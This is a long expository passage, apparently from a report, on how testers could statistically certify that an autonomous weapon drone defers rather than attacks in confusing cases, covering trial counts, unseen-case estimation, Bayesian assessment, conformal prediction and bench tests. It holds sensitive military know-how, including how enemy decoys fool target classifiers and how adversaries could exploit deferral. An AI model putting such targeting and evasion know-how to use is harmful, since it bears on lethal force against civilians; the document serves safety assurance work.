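Suppose testers stage 75 ambiguous scenes, 75 novel objects, 75 decoys and 75 late changes, and the drone defers in all 300. This supports a 1% limit on the failure rate only if the four kinds are equally common in use. For any one kind, the testers have 75 trials without a failure, which support a limit of 3.9%. If the drone then goes to a front where nearly every confusing case is a decoy, the tests support only the 3.9% limit. To support 1% for each kind, the testers need 299 trials of each without a failure, or 1,196 in all, and with 50 kinds they need almost 15,000.

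The weights also matter within each kind. Testers usually pick harder decoys rather than a random sample, so the failure rate in their tests doesn't match the rate among decoys in the field. If they know how much they favored hard decoys, they can correct for it by reweighting the results, a method called importance sampling. No fixed set of weights works if an opponent picks the decoys.

Enrichment is much better at finding faults than at estimating rates. Suppose a drone's only fault is that it attacks one decoy transmitter in five, and decoys appear in one encounter out of 100,000. A representative test of 3,000 encounters has a 0.6% chance of exposing the fault. The 75 decoys in the enriched test would almost certainly expose it.

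In Zhao and colleagues' model, a test that spreads its trials evenly over many kinds of scenario finds a fault sooner than random driving only if the kind containing the fault is rarer on the road than in the test. If that kind is common on the road, random driving finds the fault sooner, because the even test runs most of its trials on other kinds. The first case usually applies to deferral, because confusing situations of every kind are rare.

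The number of faults repaired doesn't show how safe the weapon has become. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM systems, where more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of those would hardly change the failure rate. Applying this argument to a weapon needs some care, because a fault that causes only one failure in a long war may still lead to the destruction of a school, and thousands of copies of the drone would all have it.

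### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

An enriched test cannot include kinds of confusing case that nobody has listed, but testers can estimate how often such kinds will turn up. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and said it came from his colleague Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code.

Suppose surveillance aircraft have recorded 500 confusing encounters where the drone will operate, and analysts have sorted them into kinds. Some kinds, such as ambulances close to a target, appear dozens of times, while twelve kinds appear only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next confusing encounter will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the total number of encounters. Here the estimate is 12/500, or 2.4%.

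This works because a recording chosen at random from the 500 can stand in for one that hasn't happened yet. Its kind would be new to someone who had seen only the other 499 if and only if that kind appears once in the whole set, which is true of 12 of the 500 recordings.

Software testers have used the estimate for some years. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds random inputs to another program to make it crash, and treated newly discovered behaviors like new species in a forest. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a fuzzing campaign has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same idea to reports from test users, to estimate the share of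 future users who will encounter an unknown defect.

The drone may well defer in the 2.4% of confusing cases that are of new kinds, but these cases limit what the enriched test can prove. Suppose 598 clean trials, in the right proportions, have shown that the drone attacks in fewer than 0.5% of confusing cases of the known kinds. These make up 97.6% of the total, so they add up to 0.49 percentage points to the overall rate. That leaves 0.51 points for the new kinds, so to stay below 1% overall, the drone can attack in no more than about 21% of those cases. If it attacked in all of them, its overall rate could reach 2.9%. Testers could look for evidence of how the drone handles new kinds by leaving whole kinds out of the training data and checking whether it defers when it meets them.

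The estimate overstates the unseen share only on average, so it is also less cautious than the word "bound" in the 2026 paper's title suggests. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in 53% of samples of 25 reports and 89% of samples of 100. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) finds that the estimate's bias depends strongly on the probability of the rarest kind, which nobody knows. In the drone example, chance could easily have produced 6 or 18 single sightings instead of 12, which would have made the estimate 1.2% or 3.6%. A certifier should add a margin for this.

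This method fails altogether in several situations. The most tempting mistake is to apply it to an enriched test. If testers write 500 scenes and twelve kinds of scene appear only once, the resulting 2.4% estimates how often the next scene they write would be of a new kind, which depends on their imagination and not on the battlefield. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas give a similar warning about public bug archives, where most defects have a single report however many people ran into them. The recordings have to come from real encounters. If one encounter in 10,000 is confusing, it takes 5 million encounters to collect 500 confusing ones, so this method also needs a very large number of encounters when the cases are rare.

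Linked recordings also make the estimate unreliable. If 200 of the 500 come from one column of refugees on one afternoon, they will repeat a few kinds many times and make the region look better explored than it is. Mixing recordings from different years has a similar effect, because the population that produced them has changed.

The number of trials needed depends most on what counts as a kind of situation. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the method from kinds never seen to kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times, and tried it on recordings from wearable motion sensors. One public dataset had 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone. Sorting it by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well produced 78 kinds, and a larger share of what the device would meet was poorly covered. With a still finer division, about 95% of what the device would meet belonged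 to kinds with fewer than five examples. They also got about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

Analysts of drone footage can also choose how finely to divide scenes into kinds. If they treat "farm vehicle" as one kind, the harvester with steel plates is a familiar case. If they also separate scenes by make, color, armor and camera angle, nearly every recording is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. A sensible division would put two scenes in the same kind only if there is evidence that the weapon treats them alike, and analysts should settle on it before they start counting.

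### Where testing alone runs out

The figures so far are for a limit of 1% or 0.1% per confusing case. Safety engineers often need far lower rates, and two papers from 1993 explain why no one can demonstrate them by testing.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical flight-control requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission be one in a billion. A system with that failure rate runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testers would need about 1.1 million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

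Many engineers hoped to avoid this much testing by fixing faults one at a time, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed six faults. On the fitted line, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs. But failures become rarer as the software improves, and waiting for the 23rd fault to appear would take about 340,000 years.

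Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing, then under a standard mathematical model of that ignorance, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is exactly one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give the system an even chance of surviving the next thousand, but provide very little evidence about the next million. By the same reasoning, a drone that has deferred in all 299 confusing cases it was tested on has roughly an even chance of handling another 299 without a mistake.

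Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to driving. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Real fleets have fatal crashes, which increase the distance required. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and a good chance of proving a 20% improvement on human drivers would require 11 billion. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, the zero-failure distance is only 3.9 million miles.

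According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

How far these limits apply to an autonomous weapon depends on what officials ask for. An aircraft's flight computer has to be right many times a second for decades. Deferral is more like the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which has to work only when something unusual happens. Engineers rate such systems by the probability of failure each time they are needed. If planners expect a fleet of drones to meet 1,000 confusing cases in a campaign and will accept one wrongful attack on average, the failure limit is 0.1% per confusing case. Showing that the drones meet it takes 2,995 trials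 without a failure, which is feasible at least in simulation. If planners want fewer than one wrongful attack in a billion encounters of all sorts, and one encounter in 10,000 is confusing, the limit drops to one failure in 100,000 confusing cases, which would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time drops from a million years to 16 days. They gave this little weight, because such systems usually need more time per input and someone still has to check every answer. The exception only partly applies to deferral. Confusing cases may come once a month, but the drone's software classifies images constantly, and a wrong answer on an ordinary road could also start an attack.

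### Counting what assessors knew beforehand

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor use what was learned before the first trial, which the zero-failure rule leaves out. The assessor describes beliefs about the unknown failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the rate is below the limit. Most people expect "95% confidence" to mean that this probability is 95%.

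The weak point is the prior, because nobody can honestly specify a complete distribution for the error rate of a new weapon. When tests produce few failures or none, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by not requiring a complete prior. In the version Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assessors give only the probability θ that the system already meets a stricter engineering goal ε and a lower bound on the failure rate. The method then finds the prior that fits both statements and leads to the least favorable conclusion.

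After *n* trials without failure, the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at the goal ε and the rest just above the limit *p*. The probability that the system meets the limit is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the limit on the drone's failure rate is 1% and the engineering goal is 0.1%. Assessors who are 90% sure beforehand that the drone meets the goal need 83 clean trials to be 95% confident that it is within the limit. If they are 50% sure they need 326, and if they are 10% sure they need 569. The ordinary rule requires 299. For the car, a strong prior likewise cut the 275 million miles to 69 million, and a weak one raised them to 476 million.

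So the method can save almost three-quarters of the trials, but only for assessors who can justify being 90% sure that the weapon is ten times better than it needs to be. A company's good record is weak evidence for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started out ignorant should expect the next project to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the company would need to have built eight comparable weapons, all successful.

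Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source of prior confidence, which is a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings a car to a stop. Engineers can verify it by conventional means because it need not use machine learning. A drone's rule for breaking off when its time runs out is a component of that sort, so high prior confidence in it may be reasonable, but the classifier that has to detect something odd about a harvester is not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes this point about cars, whose software "cannot be expected to be fault-free" because it relies on imperfect machine learning. A strong prior is therefore hardest to defend for the kinds of deferral with the least evidence.

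The saving also disappears with the first failure. Suppose the assessors who were 90% sure had set the floor at 0.01%, and the drone attacks in one confusing case. By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, they need 539 trials in total instead of 83, more than the 473 under the ordinary rule. The method can never support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how many trials pass without a failure, because the assessors expressed no belief about lower failure rates.

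*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) studies a case closer to deferral, in which a monitor either lets a car carry out its planned maneuver or intervenes. The monitor can fail to intervene or intervene needlessly, just as a weapon can fail to defer or defer needlessly. The paper examines what happens if the log records that the monitor failed but not which of these errors it made.

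The type of error matters only after a failure, but then it matters a great deal. If the assessors' prior evidence allows that one type might be practically impossible, then seeing an error of that type can reduce their confidence to zero, and no number of clean trials will then restore it. They can recover if they can justify a minimum rate for each type, but in one example this took about a thousand times as many clean trials as it did in an analysis that lumped the two types together. An assessor who works from a plain count of failures may therefore believe the analysis is conservative when it is far too optimistic. Weapon logs should record which type of error occurred each time.

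### What the figures take for granted

Every number in this section depends on the assumptions that the trials are independent, the software stays the same, and the test environment matches the one where the weapon will operate. Testers of autonomous weapons will have trouble meeting each of these assumptions.

Trials aren't independent when testers reuse scenes. Suppose they build 30 confusing scenes and fly the drone through each one ten times, for a total of 300 flights. If the software reacts to a scene the same way every time, the nine repeat flights add no information. The testers then have 30 clean trials, which support an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would support. A simulator makes this mistake easier, since an engineer can produce 10,000 versions of one schoolyard overnight by moving the sun. Counting video frames as trials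 is worse, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

Salako and Muhammad let assessors assign a probability to the trials being independent, and otherwise allowed each result to depend on the one before. As the number of trials without failure grew, the worst-case confidence rose at first and then fell toward zero, because a very long run without failure could also mean that the system had been working in a long stretch of easy conditions. For example, a drone may have flown without failure for two years over the same empty desert, and more flights there won't improve its record.

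Strictly, the trial count goes back to zero whenever engineers change the software, even to repair a fault that the test has just exposed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. They see a long run without failure afterward as the only way to gain confidence in a repair.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. Suppose a program keeps submitting new versions, each with a 1% error rate, until one completes 299 clean trials. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so after ten versions the chance that at least one has passed is about 40%. If testers report only the successful attempt, they will have certified a weapon that passed by chance. They should publish the number of attempts and use new, hidden scenes each time.

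After a small change, testing may not have to start from zero. Zhao and colleagues calculated in 2020 how much of the old evidence still counts. In their example, a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death that a strong prior requires, and then receives an update. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million more. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessors started with a strong belief that the old version met the engineering goal, but have only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse than the old. For a classifier that engineers retrain every few weeks, 99% confidence that each new version is no worse would be hard to defend without testing that claim separately.

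The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city or an unchanged drone moves to another front. New terrain brings different confusing cases and changes how common they are. A drone that attacks in 1% of confusing cases makes one wrongful attack per million encounters in a desert where one encounter in 10,000 is confusing. In a town where one in 50 is confusing, it makes one per 5,000 encounters, or 200 times as many, even though its rate of missed deferrals is the same.

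## Mathematical guarantees for systems that abstain

Trials measure the error rate of a finished weapon. Engineers can also choose an error limit first and then set the deferral rule so that, under stated assumptions, the software provably stays within it. The theory comes from research on classifiers that may refuse to answer, and much of it requires no knowledge of how the software works. But it does require assumptions about the cases the weapon will meet, and these are hardest to defend for confusing cases.

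### Weighing a wrongful attack against a deferral

The best-known deferral rule comes from a 1970 paper by Chao K. Chow, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits with the idea of giving abstention a price. Let a wrongful attack cost *L* and a deferral cost *c*, in any unit, and let a correct attack cost nothing. If the target is valid with probability *p*, attacking costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The drone should therefore attack only when

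(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

If planners consider a wrongful attack 1,000 times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is 0.999. For a ship's gun facing a possible missile, they might set *L* at only four times *c*, which lowers the threshold to 0.75.

A threshold of 0.999 is useful only if the software's probabilities are accurate at that level. Of the objects it rates as 99.9% likely to be valid targets, about one in 1,000 should turn out not to be. If the true figure is one in 50, each of these attacks has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000*c*, or 20 times the loss from deferring, and the threshold still allows it. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need 2,995 objects rated at about 99.9%, all of them valid targets, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate at that level is below 0.1%.

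*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. Separate thresholds would help if the software were overconfident about howitzers but not trucks, but they would not help with the armored harvester that the software rates as a near-certain howitzer, because it would face the same threshold as the real howitzers.

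It is also hard to assign numerical penalties to errors and refusals. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubted that anyone could do this meaningfully for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. It is no easier for weapons, since the harm from a wrongful attack depends on whether the object was an empty truck or a full school bus. Officials who can't agree on the penalties may still agree on a maximum acceptable error rate.

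### Setting a threshold to meet an error limit

Selective classification treats that error rate as a limit and looks for the highest coverage within it. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the extreme case of no errors. Its learner keeps every candidate rule that fits the training data perfectly and answers only when all these rules agree. If the true rule is among them, a unanimous answer can't be wrong.

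With a finite list of candidate rules, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases refused shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* as the number of training examples, *m*, grows. With an infinite list, the guarantee can become useless. For example, for rules that separate two classes with a straight line or a flat surface, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of cases on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must refuse every case. The method does much better on some easier distributions, but it always assumes that a perfect rule exists, and none does for an ambiguous scene such as the soldier with one hand behind a wall.

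Geifman and El-Yaniv accepted a small error rate in exchange for a procedure that works with any trained network:

1. Engineers run the network on labeled images that it did not see in training and sort them by its confidence, which is the score of its top answer.
2. They try a threshold and count the images above it, *a*, and the errors among these, *k*.
3. They calculate the highest error rate *b* that is still plausible, meaning the rate at which the chance of *k* errors or fewer in *a* images is only δ.
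4. If *b* is within the limit, they lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise they raise it. They repeat this until the search has narrowed to a single threshold.

Each extra threshold tested is another chance to pass by luck, so the procedure divides the permitted risk of a false guarantee among the steps. If no accepted encounter contains an error, step 3 reduces to the zero-failure rule with a smaller δ. For a drone program with 6,000 recorded encounters, the search takes 13 steps. Supporting a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence then requires at least 5,558 accepted encounters without an error, compared with 2,995 if engineers fixed the threshold beforehand.

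The table shows how much coverage Geifman and El-Yaniv's networks kept at various limits, with 99.9% confidence in each limit.

| Image collection | Limit 1% | Limit 2% | Limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 79% | 85% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | not reported | 21% | 45% |
| ImageNet, top answer must be right | not reported | 26% | 49% |
| ImageNet, any of five answers may be right | 38% | 59% | 88% |

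*Coverage on separate test images. The ImageNet figures are for the ResNet-50 network.*

On new test images, the error rate stayed below the calculated bound every time. Newer networks are more accurate and would refuse fewer images, but for any one network, a stricter error limit generally means more refusals. For a drone, many of those refusals would be needless deferrals.

### Conformal prediction

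Conformal prediction is a way to get a guarantee from scores that may be badly wrong as probabilities. It uses a collection of solved cases to work out how far to trust the scores, and then produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. (Statisticians call that probability "coverage", which is unrelated to the share of encounters in which a weapon acts.)

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person a question. In one example, the instruction is to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the researchers add "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. The method then works as follows:

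1. People mark the right option in 400 example situations.
2. For each situation, the researchers subtract the model's score for the right option from 1. A high result means that the model gave the right option a low score.
3. They sort the 400 results. For an error limit of 15%, they take the 341st smallest, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. Call this value *q*.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − *q*.
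5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its result is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The right option is in the set whenever that result is among the lowest 341, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%.

This argument holds even when the model is poor, though the robot then asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, the plans still met the 85% target, but the rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%. An unlucky set of 400 examples could weaken the guarantee, so they tightened the calculation until it held for 99% of possible sets. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on whole sequences and used the lowest score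 in each, because every action affects what the robot sees next.

In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot arrived at the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked. But it completed only 76% of the tasks, because it could not always execute its plans. The guarantee assumes that it can, that people answer correctly, and that the text describing the scene is accurate. For a drone, that last assumption is often in doubt. If the text calls the harvester a howitzer, the guarantee does not cover the drone's decision whether to attack it.

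The guarantee also counts successful requests for help as successes. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of trials, and its plan was wrong in 13% of all trials. If all the wrong plans had come in trials where it acted alone, 39% of its unaided plans would have been wrong, even though the robot met its target. For a weapon, the error rate among unaided attacks matters more, and only a bound on selective risk limits it directly.

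Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) later tried to close the gap between plans and actions in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot generated ten possible movements and predicted the result of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, described the results in words and chose the one that fitted the instruction, or "none of the above". The researchers calibrated the choice on 80 cases, half with ambiguous instructions, and met their 85% target.

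If several options remained, the robot asked a question, and if only "none of the above" remained, it asked a person to take over. On a task with a cup, people had to intervene in about 6% of the steps, compared with 16% under a method that asked for help when several copies of the control software disagreed. The "none of the above" option is worth copying in a weapon, because a classifier without one has to assign the harvester to some category it knows. However, the guarantee assumes that the descriptions of the predicted results are accurate.

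*INSIGHT* (2025) treats conformal prediction as a useful diagnostic baseline but concludes that long sequences of actions need methods designed for them. It trains a separate model that uses a robot's internal probabilities to predict when the robot needs help.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, certified whole task runs instead of single steps. Their simulated robot arm acts when its estimated error is below a threshold and otherwise asks an expert, which in the experiments was another program. For each candidate threshold, they ran the arm on a set of calibration tasks and counted the failures. They kept the thresholds whose failure counts would be unlikely to be so low if the true failure rate were at the allowed limit, and chose the one that led to the fewest requests.

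The arm met its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. The targets were modest, though, and the arm needed a lot of help. In the hardest setting, the target was 40% and the arm asked for help at 66% of its decision points. A drone program could use the same method, since a simulated flight can run until the fallback action is complete and then count as one success or failure. The program would have to recalibrate after each software update, as Liu and colleagues did with fresh tasks whenever they added examples to the arm's memory.

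### What an average can hide

These guarantees limit the average error rate over cases like those in the calibration data. If a share *p* of encounters is confusing and the overall error rate is at most ε, the missed-deferral rate can be as high as ε/*p*, which happens when every error is a missed deferral. With *p* and ε both at 1%, that is 100%. The weapon that never defers had a 1% error rate in the earlier example, so even it would meet a 1% guarantee.

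If one encounter in 100 is confusing, a guarantee of at most one error in 1,000 encounters limits missed deferrals to 10% of confusing cases. Limiting them to 1% requires a guarantee of at most one error in 10,000 encounters. If only one encounter in 10,000 is confusing, the same 1% limit requires a guarantee of at most one error in a million, which takes about 3 million representative encounters without an error to establish. Testers would need as many encounters if they simply waited for confusing cases to turn up, so the guarantee doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

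The guarantee also fails if the source of the cases changes. The proof of conformal prediction assumes that the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which isn't true if an enemy chooses the case because it fools the software.

Without assumptions about the data, a guarantee for each individual scene is not a practical remedy. A drone's camera almost never records exactly the same scene twice, so there are no data on how often the software errs in any one scene. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that a method that predicts a range of values can give such a guarantee only if its ranges are infinitely wide on average. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports that methods that predict a set of answers likewise produce a trivial set. A drone with such a guarantee would hardly ever attack. Statisticians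 can get further by assuming that similar scenes have similar right answers, but a good decoy violates this assumption because it looks like a real target and has a different right answer.

### Guarantees for groups of cases

Testers can get a separate guarantee for each group of cases. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) describes the direct approach, which is to divide the calibration data by class and run the conformal procedure separately on each part. For a weapon, the most useful version would treat "defer" as a separate class. Testers would collect confusing scenes and record the software's "defer" score for each. The weapon would attack only if its current "defer" score was lower than the scores for almost all of those scenes.

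This limits the missed-deferral rate itself, however rare confusing cases are in the field. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 confusing scenes. With fewer, the procedure can never rule out "defer", so the drone never attacks. Even with 99, the limit holds only on average over all the collections of scenes that testers might have gathered. To be 95% confident that it holds with one particular collection, testers need 299 scenes, according to the formula that Ren and colleagues used. The zero-failure rule gives the same number, because both require the drone to defer in all 299 scenes.

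Rare groups have too few cases for this. Suppose a program has 10,000 representative recordings, and 1% of them are confusing, split evenly among the four kinds. Each kind then has 25 recordings, so the strictest limit the procedure can give for it is 1/26, or 3.8%. If only one encounter in 10,000 is confusing, the program has a single confusing recording, and the strictest limit is 50%.

Biologists have the same problem with rare species. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), on plant identification, finds that setting a separate threshold for each species produces large sets of possible answers. Similar species can be grouped instead, but those too rare to assign to a group get the ordinary average threshold. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), on predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, observes that methods for protecting groups such as those defined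 by race and sex usually deal with groups that have plenty of calibration data. The people a weapon most needs to recognize, such as a soldier surrendering in an unusual way, may appear in the data once or not at all.

If there are too few confusing scenes, testers can stage more, but the guarantee then covers scenes like the staged ones. The hardest scene also largely determines how often the drone holds fire. If one of the 299 scenes contains a decoy so good that the "defer" score is only 0.001, the drone has to defer whenever the score is 0.001 or more, and most real radars may score that high. The program can accept the needless deferrals or keep the drone away from places where such decoys are likely. It could also remove the scene from the calibration set, but the certificate should then state that it doesn't cover decoys of that quality.

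### When software cannot learn to detect the unfamiliar

A calibration set can't include kinds of object that nobody thought of. A weapon might still handle them if it could recognize any unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) input and defer. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when software can learn to do this from familiar examples alone.

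In their model, the training data contain only known classes, while the cases the system meets in use also include an unknown share of unfamiliar ones from an unknown source. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the best available rule as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, detecting the unfamiliar ones isn't learnable, because the two can overlap. For example, a decoy transmitter's signal may be identical to a real radar's. Whether it is better to accept or reject that signal depends on how common decoys are, which can't be learned from the training data.

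Detection can also be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. The training data include examples of howitzers but don't define the limits of the category, so a vehicle that looks slightly different could be a new model of howitzer or a harvester. Fang and colleagues proved that for standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256 to the power of a million possible one-megapixel grayscale images with 256 levels of brightness. A certifier may therefore know that the software will learn with enough images, but not how many it needs.

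Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. A drone trained on armored vehicles might well learn to reject pictures of sailing boats. These theorems rule out a detector guaranteed to work on everything it might encounter, so a supplier who offers a guarantee should have to state which unfamiliar objects it covers.

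*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) lets the amount of data needed depend on the particular sources, which makes several of the impossible cases possible, but not all of them. This result helps a certifier less than an engineer, because nobody can calculate the amount of data in advance without knowing what the unfamiliar objects will be.

### Abstaining when an opponent chooses the cases

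*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds against an opponent who knows the software completely and can present any inputs. The guarantee requires the software to receive a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before it selects which ones to answer.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for an alternative classifier that gives the same answers on all the training examples but different answers on many of the test inputs. Where the two disagree, the training data don't determine which is right, so the algorithm abstains. It repeats the search until no alternative disagrees on more than a small share of the remaining test inputs. This resembles El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimous vote, but Rejectron uses the test inputs to direct its search for disagreement.

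With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, the share of test inputs that the algorithm answers wrongly is at most

ε = √(2*d* log₂(2*n*)/*n*) + log₂(1/δ)/*n*,

with probability 1 − δ. The same limit applies to the share of ordinary inputs, from the same source as the training data, that it refuses. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way.

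A classifier that adds up nine weighted measurements and compares the total with a cutoff has a *d* of 10. For a limit of 1%, it needs about 4.6 million labeled examples and as many test inputs. If *d* is a million, which is plausible for a neural network, the number rises to about 800 billion. A better algorithm would not reduce these numbers much in general. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families of classifiers, the number of examples must grow in proportion to *d*/ε², so a limit ten times as strict takes about 100 times as much data.

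These guarantees also assume that the family of rules contains a perfect one, and that this rule stays the same between training and use. Ambiguous scenes can make the first assumption false, because no rule gets all of them right. If even the best rule makes errors at a rate η, no method can in general bring the combined rate of errors and refusals below a level proportional to √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

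The guarantee puts no fixed limit on refusals either. The share of refused inputs can rise by as much as the share the opponent has altered. If an enemy filled a valley with strange vehicles, a drone using this method might defer on all of them. This would protect anyone there by accident, but it would also give the enemy an easy way to stop the drone from attacking. A certificate based on the guarantee would therefore not ensure that the drone could still do its job.

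The algorithm's need for a batch of inputs is probably the greatest obstacle to using it in a weapon. An opponent who finds one input that fools the software can use it repeatedly, and because each copy looks ordinary by itself, only the repetition is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this with handwritten letters by repeating ones that a classifier had misread, and a version of their algorithm refused most of the copies. A drone over a schoolyard has only one signal to work from. Its operators could pool the whole fleet's recordings each night and might discover a decoy that the enemy had used 50 times that day, but by then the drones could already have attacked it.

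## Tests on recorded images and scenes

A bench test is the cheapest way to find out how often software defers. Evaluators run the software on stored images or video, without the rest of the weapon, and count how often it declines to answer. Most published tests use commercial models that answer questions about pictures. These models answer most unanswerable questions unless someone tells them they may decline, and some then decline far too often. Fewer tests use radar or infrared images, and they mainly show that a system can have many problems despite a high accuracy score.

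### How a bench test is built

A bench test needs items that the software should answer and items that it should decline, preferably in pairs that differ in one detail. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made multiple-choice questions about pictures unsolvable by removing the right option, offering only options that didn't fit the question, or attaching the question to the wrong picture. GPT-4V and most other models of the time struggled. *Dr. No* (2026) describes the benchmark's "dual accuracy", which gives credit only if a model answers the solvable version correctly and declines the unsolvable one. A pair for testing a weapon might show a howitzer on a road and an armored harvester on the same road.

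Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, made 1,404 pairs of short videos with a physics simulator. In one version the viewer can see how a collision ends or where a ball lands, and in the other a wall hides the outcome or the clip stops too early. Their score is

accuracy × max(0, *a* − *f*),

where accuracy is the share of answerable videos that the model gets right, *a* is the share of unanswerable ones it declines and *f* is the share of answerable ones it declines. A model that always declines scores zero, and so does one that never does.

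Evaluators must also withhold some test items from the engineers, as the Pentagon's 2024 manual requires. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) divided 1,852 questions about unedited photographs into 1,226 for training, 326 for tuning and 300 for the final test.

Questions like these are hard to label correctly. One AI model wrote the questions, and a second checked whether the photographs lacked the answers, passing only 926 of 4,066 candidates. A human expert then checked 100 test questions and found 93 labels correct, six wrong and one borderline. If 6% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect system will appear to fail about 6% of the time, so a set of this quality can't confirm a missed-deferral rate of 1%, no matter how large it is.

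A subtler fault is that test items may contain cues that reveal the label. He and Chen trained a small classifier to predict, from only the text and answer options, whether a question was answerable. On the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues, it was right 90% of the time, and almost always right on the part where the correct option had been removed. In another benchmark, whose makers had blanked out cells in tables, a classifier that received only the image was right in 99.7% of cases. On He and Chen's own set, text-only and image-only classifiers did no better than chance. A weapon program could easily make the same mistake. If it filmed all its confusing scenes on one overcast afternoon, the software could pass the test by learning to defer under gray skies.

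### What a published score means when confusing cases are rare

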